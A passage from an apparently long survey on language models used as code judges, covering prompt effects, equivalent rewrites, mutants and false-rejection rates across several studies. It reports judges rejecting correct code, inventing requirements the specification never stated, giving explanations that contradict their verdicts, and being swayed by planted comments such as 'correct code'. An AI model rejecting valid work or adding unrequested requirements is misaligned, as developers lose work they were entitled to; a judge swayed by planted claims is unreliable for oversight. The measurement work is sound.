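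One repair concerned a Rust program that used memory after releasing it, a fault that the analyser LockBud had correctly reported. GPT-4o changed the program so that the memory stayed available, and Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects illegal use of memory, confirmed that the fault was gone. LockBud still gave the warning, and its developers confirmed within a day that it was a false alarm. Rewrites alone might never have exposed this error, because LockBud could have given the same false warning on every equivalent version of the repaired program. A code judge can be tested in the same way by repairing a program that it has rightly rejected, confirming the repair with tests, and checking whether the judge now accepts the program.

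LLM4SAST found 66 faults in six analysers: 35 false negatives, 17 false positives and 14 crashes. Semantics-preserving rewrites exposed 31 of them, repairs 19 and inserted faults 16. Zhang and colleagues state that developers confirmed or fixed 32, although their breakdown by analyser adds up to 36. LLM4SAST discards any variant that triggers a type of warning absent from the original report, on the assumption that GPT-4o has made a mistake. This removes spurious findings, but it must also remove any false positive of a new type. A tester of code judges who discarded every rewrite that drew a new objection would likewise lose false objections to correct code, which are the cases that matter here.

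### Conditions that code judges do not meet

Three conditions helped these methods succeed, and a code judge meets them only in part.

| | Compilers | Static analysers | Code judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What defines a right answer** | The language standard | A written description of each rule | The specification of each task |
| **Same input, run again** | Normally the same output | Normally the same warnings | The verdict may change |
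| **Who can confirm an error** | The compiler's developers | The analyser's developers | Someone who knows what the specification means |

A language standard such as C's defines what a valid program must do. Le and colleagues had to avoid programs with undefined behaviour, for which the standard allows any output, but deleting code that never runs cannot introduce it. Testers of code judges can use the rules of Python to determine whether two functions behave alike, but not whether either function does what an English specification asks. A judge might accept one of two equivalent functions on a loose reading of the specification and reject the other on a strict reading. The verdicts would be inconsistent, but nobody could call the rejection false without first settling which reading was right.

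Static analysers fall between compilers and code judges, because their documentation also describes the rules in ordinary language. But an analyser has a fixed list of rules, and its developers can decide what each one covers. PMD had 274 rules when Zhang and colleagues tested it. A code judge, by contrast, may receive a new specification with every program.

The second condition is that the tool gives the same output every time. Even conventional tools need some care, since SpotBugs caught one fault in a program compiled with Java 8 but missed it with newer versions. Once the tester has fixed such settings, a single difference between two reports is good evidence that the rewrite caused it. The evidence is weaker with a language model, because a flipped verdict may only reflect variation between repeated runs. Zheng and colleagues note that details of the hardware and software can change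 a model's output even when it always picks the most probable next word.

The third condition is that somebody can confirm each error. Le and colleagues found many bugs in ICC, Intel's C compiler, but stopped testing it because they had no direct contact with its developers. GCC and LLVM had public bug trackers, where developers could trace a fault to a particular optimisation and repair it. Developers cannot trace an LLM judge's false rejection to a faulty line of code in this way. If the specification is clear, people can still confirm that the verdict was wrong by testing the rejected program, but they may not find out why the judge gave it.

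The cause of a failure is also harder to isolate in a code judge than in a compiler. Before reporting a compiler bug, Le and colleagues shortened the program, often from thousands of lines to a dozen or so, while checking that the bug remained. They could remove almost anything because a compiler must handle every valid program. A program given to a code judge must still carry out its task after every cut, or the correct verdict changes.

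Finally, these studies counted distinct faults and did not measure how often a tool goes wrong. Orion's tests involved millions of programs and variants, and the count of 147 bugs does not give the share that failed. Overcorrection is a rate, so testing a code judge also requires counting the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same and choosing programs that resemble the judge's ordinary work. Research on learned models of code has moved towards measuring rates. All 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed use metamorphic testing to assess robustness, which in this field means how well a model's predictions hold up when the code changes but its behaviour does not.

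## Labelled benchmarks: how often judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen measured false rejection rates on three public sets of Python exercises. HumanEval has 164 handwritten tasks, and most of its descriptions include examples of input and output. They also used more than 500 tasks from MBPP, which usually describes a task in one sentence. QuixBugs consists of 40 classic algorithms, each with a known bug.

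Jin and Chen published the work in two stages. The short paper *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025, covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the 2026 study, they added the faulty programs, replaced the Claude model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and included two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Much stronger models have come out since, so the study is now more useful for its findings on prompts than as a measure of current judges.

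### The effect of asking for explanations and fixes

The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model in the 2026 study rejected under three prompts, listed in order. The first prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
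| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

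Even when asked only for a verdict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. In all 15 comparisons, the longest prompt produced more false rejections than the shortest. GPT-4o's false rejection rate more than doubled on HumanEval and MBPP. Claude's rose by four to ten percentage points, although it was already high on MBPP.

The middle prompt had a less consistent effect. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, but it made Mistral more lenient on all three benchmarks and barely affected Gemini. Also asking for a fix slightly lowered Llama's rejection rate. The 2025 paper describes a consistent decline in accuracy as prompts became more complex, but its results include exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, wrongly rejected 43.1% of the MBPP programs with the shortest prompt and 33.9% when also asked for an explanation.

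Some of these figures are also less certain than their decimals suggest. When Jin and Chen later tested a filter that runs the model's proposed fix, they reported new pre-filter rates for the longest prompt. GPT-4o's were within 2.5 points of the table's. Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's rates were 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0%, all slightly below its rates with the shortest prompt. Gemini's increase from the shortest prompt to the longest may therefore not be real, but GPT-4o's is too large to be in doubt.

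The gap between the two studies is wider still. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's reference solutions in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026, but its rates on MBPP were almost identical (36.3% and 35.9%). Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 AI-written programs and HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. They ran every configuration three times and report standard deviations below two percentage points for both kinds of error. The wording of the prompt or an update to the model is a likelier cause. Jin and Chen warn that small changes in phrasing can shift the rates and that providers keep changing their models. A false rejection rate therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, and a team that changes either has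 to measure it again.

### Why a longer prompt might make a judge stricter

All three prompts ask for the verdict first. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so writing the explanation afterwards cannot have led the models to find more faults. The instruction to explain what is wrong and supply a fix can still influence the verdict, because the model reads it before replying. Jin and Chen acknowledge that such an instruction may imply a different standard of review, for example that the reviewer should also enforce good practice. Part of the increase could then reflect a change in the question the model is answering.

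Two other prompts in the 2025 paper support the idea that extra steps are not harmful in themselves. Both put the analysis before the verdict and leave out the request for a fix. Under the "two-phase reflective" prompt, the model has to list everything the specification requires and then check the code against each item. Under the "behavioral comparison" prompt, it has to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two.

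The behavioral comparison prompt lowered GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 47.6% to 14.6% on HumanEval and from 37.5% to 10.0% on QuixBugs. Jin and Chen report that both prompts improved results across all models and benchmarks, but in their own figures the two-phase prompt raised GPT-4o's rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%, and the behavioral comparison raised Gemini's there from 33.5% to 37.5%. The experiment included no faulty programs, so the lower rates might also come from the judge accepting more programs whether or not they were correct.

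Jin and Chen attribute the improvement to no longer asking for a fix and to separating the reading of the specification from the audit of the code. The request for a fix cannot be the whole cause, because in the same paper GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval rose from 47.6% to 78.0% when the prompt asked for an explanation but no fix. To separate the possible causes, a tester could keep the request for an explanation and only move the verdict to the end.

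### The trade against false acceptances

In the 2026 study, GPT-4o accepted fewer faulty programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but it rejected many more correct ones. With the shortest prompt, it rejected 43 of HumanEval's 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of the 164 faulty ones. With the longest, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no faulty ones. That is 77 more false rejections and 4 fewer false acceptances, or about 19 added false rejections for each false acceptance prevented. On MBPP, false rejections rose from 184 to 451 while false acceptances fell from 19 to nearly zero, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

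Half of the programs in these tests are faulty. If nine in ten submissions were correct, as for the team imagined at the start, a strict prompt would cause well over 100 false rejections for each false acceptance it prevented. Jin and Chen accept that such a prompt can still make sense where accepting a fault would be intolerable. For ordinary development, they advise teams to control false rejections explicitly.

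With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught all 164 bugs on HumanEval, which is a perfect score if a tester counts only bugs caught. But it satisfied the directional relation, which also requires it to accept the correct program, on only 44 of the 164 pairs.

Mistral showed the opposite trade-off on HumanEval. When it had to explain its verdicts, its false rejection rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. For Llama, both error rates sometimes rose. On QuixBugs, the longest prompt raised its false rejection rate from 52.5% to 77.5% and its false acceptance rate from 27.5% to 30.0%. With that prompt, it accepted 12 of the 40 faulty programs and 9 of the 40 correct ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that a program worked.

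The comparison of prompts also amounts to a metamorphic test, in which the tester changes the instructions but not the program. Asking for an explanation does not affect whether a program meets its specification, so the two verdicts should agree. GPT-4o accepted 125 of HumanEval's 328 correct and faulty programs with the shortest prompt and 44 with the longest, so at least 81 verdicts changed.

Suppose that exactly 81 programs received different verdicts under the two prompts. A team with no answer key could then have concluded that at least 12% of the 656 verdicts were wrong, about half the 25% found using the labels. The remaining errors would come from 43 correct programs that GPT-4o rejected under both prompts, which the comparison would have missed.

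### The reasons given for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the main reason the model gave. Four of their twelve categories account for 87.2% of the explanations. The examples in the table are invented explanations that a judge might give for rejecting the first section's correct function, which adds up the even numbers in a list.

| Reason | Share | Invented example |
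|---|---|---|
| **Logic error:** the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% | "The function does not accumulate the even numbers correctly" |
| **Added requirement:** the code violates a condition that the specification never stated | 14.1% | "The function should raise an error if the list is empty" |
| **Boundary error:** the code is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% | "The condition `i < len(numbers)` skips the last number" |
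| **Misread specification:** the model mistakes what the task asks for | 11.7% | "The function should add the numbers at even positions" |

Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. Most objections were that the program would behave incorrectly, which makes it less likely that the models rejected correct code mainly for breaching good practice. The evidence is incomplete because the verdict-only prompt produced no explanations to compare.

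Logic errors were the most common reason all five models gave for rejecting correct code, from 220 claims by Gemini to 527 by Llama. These claims were often too broad to test, because the model said the algorithm was wrong without giving an input on which it failed. GPT-4o also made 169 claims of a boundary error. Jin and Chen suggest that models may treat such mistakes as proven because they are common in real code. They propose requiring a judge to cite the exact clause that the program violates and give an input that demonstrates the failure.

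These categories suggest which false rejections a rewrite could expose. Claims of logic and boundary errors, 61% of the total, concern how the code works, so a rewrite might dispel them. Added requirements and misread specifications, another 26%, concern the task itself and would probably persist, though some of the added requirements may rest on a fair reading of the task. The division is rough because a vague claim of a logic error can stem from misreading the task, and Jin and Chen did not rewrite the programs to test which objections would persist.

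### Explanations that contradict the verdict

The models' explanations did not always support their verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict, and told it not to assess the code itself. GPT-4o's own explanations contradicted its verdicts 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it had rejected the program while describing it as correct. Gemini's explanations contradicted its verdicts 147 times, but in 88% of those cases it had accepted the program while listing faults in it. Most of Llama's and Mistral's contradictions were also acceptances with explanations that listed faults.

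A team could use contradictions of this sort to find suspicious rejections with little effort, but it would find few. GPT-4o rejected correct programs more than 1,000 times under the two prompts that asked for explanations. Even if all its contradictory rejections were false, they would make up only about one in twenty of these errors. In almost all the others, the explanation agreed with the wrong verdict, at least according to GPT-4o, which assessed its own work. A developer who reads a coherent explanation therefore has little reason to suspect that the rejection is false.

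When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, they did not always diagnose the bug correctly. Under the longest prompt, their explanations for these rejections matched the recorded symptom, such as wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark.

The lower figures may understate how often judges diagnose the bug correctly. One faulty program was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12. The judge's explanation identified that condition but was counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the label was "value misuse". A developer could have fixed the bug from that explanation. But when the diagnosis is wrong, a test that inserts bugs and records only the verdict will still count the rejection as a success.

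### Older and newer judges

Not all language models overcorrect. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024) tested how well ChatGPT checked its own code and found nearly the opposite problem. When asked a direct question about its programs for one set of 164 HumanEval tasks, ChatGPT objected to only 2 of the 89 correct programs but missed 68 of the 75 faulty ones. With a prompt built around a guiding question, it caught more faults on every benchmark but wrongly flagged between 5% and 31% of the programs, depending on the benchmark and programming language. When asked for a test report, it found fewer faults than with the direct question.

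The same tradeoff appears when models check mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for finding errors, using GPT-OSS 120B on 1,000 graded examples. Stricter prompts, such as "Extreme Skeptic", missed few errors but rejected more sound proofs than lenient prompts, which missed many errors.

For code, *Pramana* (2026) comes closest to a replication with newer models. It tests panels of three reviewers on 40 pairs of correct and buggy programs from HumanEval and 60 from MBPP, and reports the majority verdict. A panel of three separate calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rejected 27.5% of the correct HumanEval programs and 66.7% of the correct MBPP programs. A panel of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 rejected fewer, 5.0% and 41.7%, and still caught all the HumanEval bugs and 96.7% of the MBPP bugs.

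The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the stronger panel on MBPP is wide, from 30.0% to 53.3%. Majority votes also hide how each model would have judged alone. A third panel, which combined Haiku with models from two other companies, did about as badly as Haiku by itself, with rejection rates of 27.5% and 60.0%, so using a variety of models was not enough to lower the rates. Some of the MBPP rejections were justified because the reviewers had found real defects that the benchmark's tests miss.

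Even so, the pattern resembles that in Jin and Chen's 2026 study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the shortest prompt rejected 26.2% of the correct programs from HumanEval and 58.5% of those from MBPP. In both studies, changing the benchmark affected the rejection rate at least as much as changing the prompt affected Claude's. An average over several benchmarks would hide this, as would a score from HumanEval alone, where the stronger panel in *Pramana* looks nearly free of overcorrection.

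More recent models also raise false alarms when they search for bugs on their own. For *PROBE* (2026), a panel assessed 100 findings from each of several coding agents, which are models that can explore and edit code independently. The panel upheld 94 of GPT-5.4's findings and rejected 5, but upheld only 62 of Claude Sonnet 5's and rejected 35. These results suggest that newer models still differ widely in how often they object to code without good reason. However, the shares are not false rejection rates, because the agents chose what to report and nobody counted the correct code they passed over.

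### One correct program per task

Paired benchmarks can show how often a judge rejects the correct programs they contain, whether it wrongly rejects code more often than it wrongly accepts it, and how changing the prompt affects both. But the programs are small, self-contained functions, and Jin and Chen caution that the rates may not hold for large codebases, where a change can depend on code the reviewer never sees.

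HumanEval and MBPP also supply only one reference solution for each task, and both have been public since 2021. If a model accepts those solutions partly because they were in its training data, its false rejection rate could be higher on a company's private code than on the benchmarks.

In the 2026 study, GPT-4o with the shortest prompt accepted 121 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Like Judge A in the earlier example, it may give the same verdict on every correct program for a given task. Or, like Judge B, it may have accepted those 121 because of how they were written. To find out, a tester has to give it a second correct program for a task where it accepted the first.

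## Rewriting programs that the judge had accepted

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, first used an answer key to measure how well eight language models judged code. They then took correct programs that the two best judges had accepted, rewrote them without changing their behaviour, and asked the same judges for new verdicts. This is the most direct test so far of whether rewriting exposes false rejections that a benchmark score misses.

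### How the judges did with an answer key

The programs came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python tasks taken from open-source projects. Each task has a description, a reference solution and tests. Many of the functions call other code in their project, which makes them harder to judge than HumanEval's self-contained exercises.

Crupi and his colleagues checked the tests before relying on them. They removed 59 tasks in which the reference solution failed its own tests, another nine in which an empty function passed, and 18 more in which a function passed even though it only returned a fixed value, such as `null` or 0. This left 184 Java and 190 Python tasks. The checks catch only the weakest tests, so a subtly faulty program could still count as correct, and if a judge rightly rejected it, that would be counted as a false rejection.

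The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and six smaller models from the DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama families. These eight models also wrote solutions to the tasks. Each judge assessed those solutions and the reference solutions, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python programs. The best of four prompts asked the model to reason step by step before giving a verdict, whereas Jin and Chen's three main prompts asked for the verdict first.

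GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but still a weak one. In Java, Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| GPT-4-turbo | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tests (kappa) | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Correct programs rejected | 28% | 54% |
| Faulty programs accepted | 50% | 35% |

In Python, the judge accepted 46% of the correct programs and 35% of the faulty ones, so its acceptance was only weak evidence that a program worked. The missing project code does not seem to be the main cause, because the results were similar on the 138 tasks that needed no outside code.

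All the judges were harsher on code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the Java reference solutions and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 72%, all of which had passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model than code from another model. But the tasks that models solve correctly are probably the easier ones, and easier programs may also be easier to judge. Comparing two correct programs for the same task keeps the difficulty of the task fixed.

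The researchers also read 15 false rejections and 15 false acceptances from each judge. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that did not appear in the program or reported a requirement as missing when the program met it. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood a statement in the program. A few of the rejections were correct, because the program had a fault that the tests had missed. Among false acceptances, 37% were caused by an overlooked bug, 32% by a lack of context and 27% by an ambiguous description.

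In about half of the false rejections, therefore, the judge was wrong about what the code contained or did. Rewriting a program might well prevent such a mistake, or cause one where the judge had read the original correctly.

### One mutant and one rewrite for each program

For the follow-up, Crupi and colleagues selected 236 Java and 96 Python programs that passed their tests and had been accepted by both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo. They generated mutants of each program with Universalmutator, which edits code by matching text patterns, and picked one at random. They then wrote one equivalent version of each program by hand.

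They took six kinds of rewrite from ProgramTransformer, a tool by Rabin and Alipour that handles Java but not Python. The table shows each kind in Java, with the number of programs that received it. The boolean example comes from *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program-repair models that uses several of the same rewrites. The other examples are invented.

| Rewrite | Original | Equivalent version | Java | Python |
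|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop exchange | `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];` | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { sum += a[i]; i++; }` | 59 | 3 |
| Reorder condition | `if (x > 0) return a; else return b;` | `if (!(x > 0)) return b; else return a;` | 45 | 23 |
| Permute statements | `int a = 1; int b = 2;` | `int b = 2; int a = 1;` | 45 | 30 |
| Boolean exchange | `boolean res = true; return res;` | `boolean res = false; return !(res);` | 0 | 2 |
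| Rename a variable | `int total = 0; return total;` | `int var = 0; return var;` | 42 | 23 |
| Insert useless code | `return total;` | `int unused = 0; return total;` | 45 | 15 |

The researchers tried the rewrites in this order, moving to the next when one did not fit the program. For example, they could not exchange a loop in a program that had none. Adding useless code was the last resort because it can be done in any program.

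These changes differ considerably in size. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) compares their effects on a program's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. Exchanging a loop removes and adds many parts of the tree, whereas swapping two statements only changes their order. Crupi and colleagues report their results only by language, so the results don't show which kinds of rewrite caused the most trouble. Even a breakdown by kind would be hard to interpret, because only programs with loops received a loop exchange, and those programs are not a random sample.

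### Correct verdicts that did not last

A judge that understood the original programs should accept every rewrite and reject every mutant. The two judges did much better on the mutants.

| Judge and language | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites rejected | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 79% | 21% | at least 88% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 64% | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | 54% | 46% | at least 88% |
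| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | 46% | 54% | 92% |

GPT-4-turbo rejected about 84 of the 332 rewrites, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 160. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more than half of the Python rewrites, although it had accepted all the originals.

Both judges had correctly accepted all 332 original programs in the labelled test, so their scores there did not show that they would reject some of the rewrites. If the researchers made no mistakes in the rewrites, every such rejection is false. In that case, half the flip rate is the exact error rate on the pairs, not just a lower bound, because both judges were right about every original.

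These percentages place GPT-4-turbo between the two imaginary judges described earlier. Judge A, which never changes its verdict, would have rejected none of the rewrites. Judge B, whose verdicts are random, would have rejected them about as often as GPT-4-turbo rejected correct programs in general, which was 28% of the time in Java and 54% in Python. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, about three quarters and two thirds of those rates. It was therefore much closer to Judge B, and a good part of its overcorrection was inconsistent in a way that rewriting can expose.

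### What selection does to the flip rate

A judge can resemble Judge B either because it reacts to how the code is written or because it gives varying answers to the same input. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Crupi and colleagues report no second run on the unchanged programs.

This gap is serious because they chose programs that a judge had accepted once, and any such group will include some that it accepted by chance. A judge whose verdicts were as random as Judge B's would reject 28% of the accepted Java programs and 54% of the Python ones if a tester resubmitted them unchanged.

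GPT-4-turbo was surely steadier than this imaginary judge, but the experiment doesn't show how much steadier. If it would have rejected 5% of the accepted Java programs when shown them again unchanged, then about 16 of the 21 percentage points would be due to rewriting. If it would have rejected 15%, only about six would be. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the request to a judge, recommends comparing a judge's stability with how often it agrees with itself on repeated input. The same baseline would have shown how much of the 21 points was due to rewriting.

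The rejections are errors whether the judge is erratic or reacts to the form of the code, but the explanation affects whether the benchmark score was misleading. If the judge is merely erratic, the measured false rejection rate of 28% is already right on average. Rewriting would then show that some of the correct verdicts were lucky, but not that the judge is worse than its score. If the judge reacts to form, and the benchmark's programs happen to be in a form it tends to accept, its false rejection rate on other code could be well above 28%.

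Rewriting the rejected programs as well would have helped to decide between these possibilities. Suppose GPT-4-turbo judges 1,000 correct Java programs, accepting 720 and rejecting 280. After a rewrite, it rejects 21% of the programs it had accepted, or about 151. If it also accepts 151 of the 280 it had rejected, the false rejection rate is still 28%. If it accepts only 50 of them, the rate rises to about 38%. Crupi and colleagues rewrote only accepted programs, so they could observe only changes from accept to reject. Their results show that GPT-4-turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on correct code, but not that it was harsher on rewritten code overall.

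The selection also had an opposite effect. Two judges had accepted every program, so the sample probably left out many of the programs that GPT-4-turbo was most likely to reject when rewritten. GPT-4-turbo might have rejected more of the rewrites if the sample had covered a wider range of correct code.

### Subtracting the rejected rewrites

Crupi and colleagues view the mutant results favorably, since both judges rejected nearly all the mutants. GPT-4-turbo did best in Python, where it rejected 97% of them. But it also rejected 36% of the harmless Python rewrites, so part of its success on the mutants may come from a tendency to reject code in general.

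The rejection rate for mutants minus the rate for rewrites shows how much more often the judge rejects a program when a bug is present. The difference would be zero for a judge that rejected both equally often and 100 percentage points for a perfect judge. For GPT-4-turbo, it is 97 − 36 = 61 points in Python and at least 88 − 21 = 67 in Java, so the judge distinguished mutants from rewrites better in Java, although the rates for mutants alone suggest the reverse. The difference for GPT-3.5-turbo is at least 42 points in Java and 38 in Python.

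All of these differences are well above zero, so both models responded to the bugs and not just to the change in the code. False rejections would still be a problem in practice, because if GPT-4-turbo judged equal numbers of Python mutants and rewrites, more than a quarter of its rejections (36 of every 133) would be wrong.

The subtraction works best when the harmful and harmless edits are otherwise alike, but here they were not. A mutant usually differs from the original in one small place, while a loop exchange rearranges several lines and an unused variable might suggest unfinished work. The 36% may therefore overstate or understate how often GPT-4-turbo would reject a program after a harmless edit as small as a mutation.

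Some of the mutants may also have been harmless. In the `while` version of the function that adds up even numbers, a mutation tool could change `i < len(numbers)` to `i != len(numbers)`. Since `i` starts at zero and goes up by one, the loop stops at the same point and the function is still correct. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) lists 19 cases in which a language model failed to recognise a pair as equivalent because this required some algebra or arithmetic. Crupi and colleagues chose their mutants at random and do not report checking that each one was incorrect. If a judge rejected a harmless mutant, the experiment counted a false rejection as a success.

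Mutants were also much easier to catch than ordinary faulty programs. GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java programs written by language models, but at most 12% of the Java mutants. An inserted bug often looks out of place in otherwise sound code, whereas an ordinary faulty program may depend on a missing piece of the project or on a vague phrase in the description. A high score on mutants is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will handle ordinary faulty programs.

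### Newer judges

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo are now outdated, and the percentages should not be applied to current models. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, which collected verdicts on accepted programs, their mutants and their structural rewrites, with the leading models of 2026. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language models that judge code, recommends measuring how often their decisions change when the code is edited without changing its behaviour.

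There is evidence that the labelled scores have improved. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) applied the same quality checks to a mixture of CoderEval and Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-4.1-mini reached a kappa of 0.54 and rejected 16% of the correct programs, but part of the gain must come from the easier tasks.

The study closest to repeating the rewriting experiment is *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, by Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026). They started from 134 programs in C++, C and Java that had passed the hidden tests of a programming contest in Japan. The problems were new, so the judges could not have seen them in training. They made 348 mutants, for instance by ending a loop one step early, and 207 harmless edits, which either added a comment or changed `i++` to `++i` in a loop header,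 where the two have the same effect.

Each judge estimated the probability that the contest would accept the program. Like Crupi and colleagues, Amin and colleagues kept only the originals that the judge had favoured, which here meant a probability of at least 0.5. The table shows how often the probability fell by more than 0.05 after the rewrite.

| Judge | After a mutation | After a harmless edit | Difference in points |
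|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.8% | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 12.0% | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.0% | 15.0% | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 7.8% | 48.3 |

Claude ranks third on mutants alone. Subtracting the reactions to harmless edits puts it level with GPT-5.2 at the top, because it reacted to only 1 of 129 such edits. Yet Claude was the least accurate of the four at telling accepted contest entries from rejected ones, and DeepSeek, which reacted most to harmless edits, was the most accurate.

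These figures count sufficiently large changes in score, not changes of verdict. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 counts although the judge still favours the program, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 does not count although the verdict changes. The harmless edits were also far milder than replacing a loop, so the low percentages do not show that newer judges would accept Crupi's rewrites. The selection problem also remains, because the judges' scores differed between identical submissions, of which the contest records included 17 pairs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

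The programs that the selection removed may matter more for overcorrection. GPT-5.2 gave 75 of the 134 accepted programs a probability below 0.5. With 0.5 as the threshold, the false rejection rate would be 56%. GPT-5.2's good result in the table comes only from the other 59 programs.

The most recent models accept faulty code more often than they reject correct code, at least when they can run it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and were told not to reject a patch over style. They wrongly rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%, but accepted at least 45% of the faulty patches at every setting. The study included no equivalent rewrites. In most of the false rejections,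 the reviewer objected to behaviour that the project's official fix shares. An equivalent rewrite would preserve that behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to remove the objection, as it might if the reviewer had objected to how the code was written.

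## Changing names, comments and unused code

Crupi and colleagues used loop exchanges and similar edits to rewrite only programs that a judge had accepted, so they could not tell whether rewriting made the judge harsher overall. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) altered every program in a balanced set, whatever the judge's first verdict. Their edits were also more superficial, changing names, comments and functions that nothing calls but not the structure of the working code.

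### Six alterations

The programs came from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. Moon and colleagues took 200 beginners' tasks in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). For each task they picked one correct submission at random and one that gave wrong answers. They removed the comments from all 2,000 programs so that the original comments could not affect the verdicts. They then altered each program in six ways.

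| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim of correctness** | The comment "correct code" at the top |
| **Expert author** | "A master of programming created this solution, ensuring definitive correctness" |
| **Novice author** | "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors" |
| **False description** | "Return the sum of the odd numbers", above a function that adds the even ones (invented example) |
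| **Random names** | `total` becomes a string of 24 random letters |
| **Unused function** | A working function from another task, which the program never calls |

A language model wrote two or three false descriptions for each program, and three of the researchers checked that the model had not changed the code.

The six main judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. Moon and colleagues told them to judge only whether the code correctly implements the task, and to give their reasoning before the verdict. The team ran every model at its least random setting and averaged three runs for the models available only through a company's service.

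### Which way the verdicts moved

An alteration that makes a judge more lenient raises its accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on faulty ones, so the share of programs it accepts is easier to follow than its accuracy. Before any alteration, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct programs and 40.5% of the faulty ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 79.7% and 34.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 66.0% and 20.6%.

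The table shows how many percentage points each alteration added to or subtracted from these shares, averaged over the five languages. The number before the slash is for correct programs, and the number after it is for faulty ones.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | +6.3 / +11.0 | +8.4 / +9.9 | +16.2 / +16.8 |
| Expert author | +1.3 / +2.1 | +1.2 / +0.3 | −1.8 / −0.2 |
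| Random names | −0.3 / +4.5 | +3.8 / +7.2 | +5.3 / +10.0 |
| Unused function | −4.3 / −1.0 | +3.6 / +2.4 | −0.1 / +2.1 |
| Novice author | −5.2 / −6.3 | −3.0 / −4.0 | −12.4 / −6.2 |
| False description | −24.5 / −17.2 | −15.5 / −9.4 | −17.5 / −5.8 |

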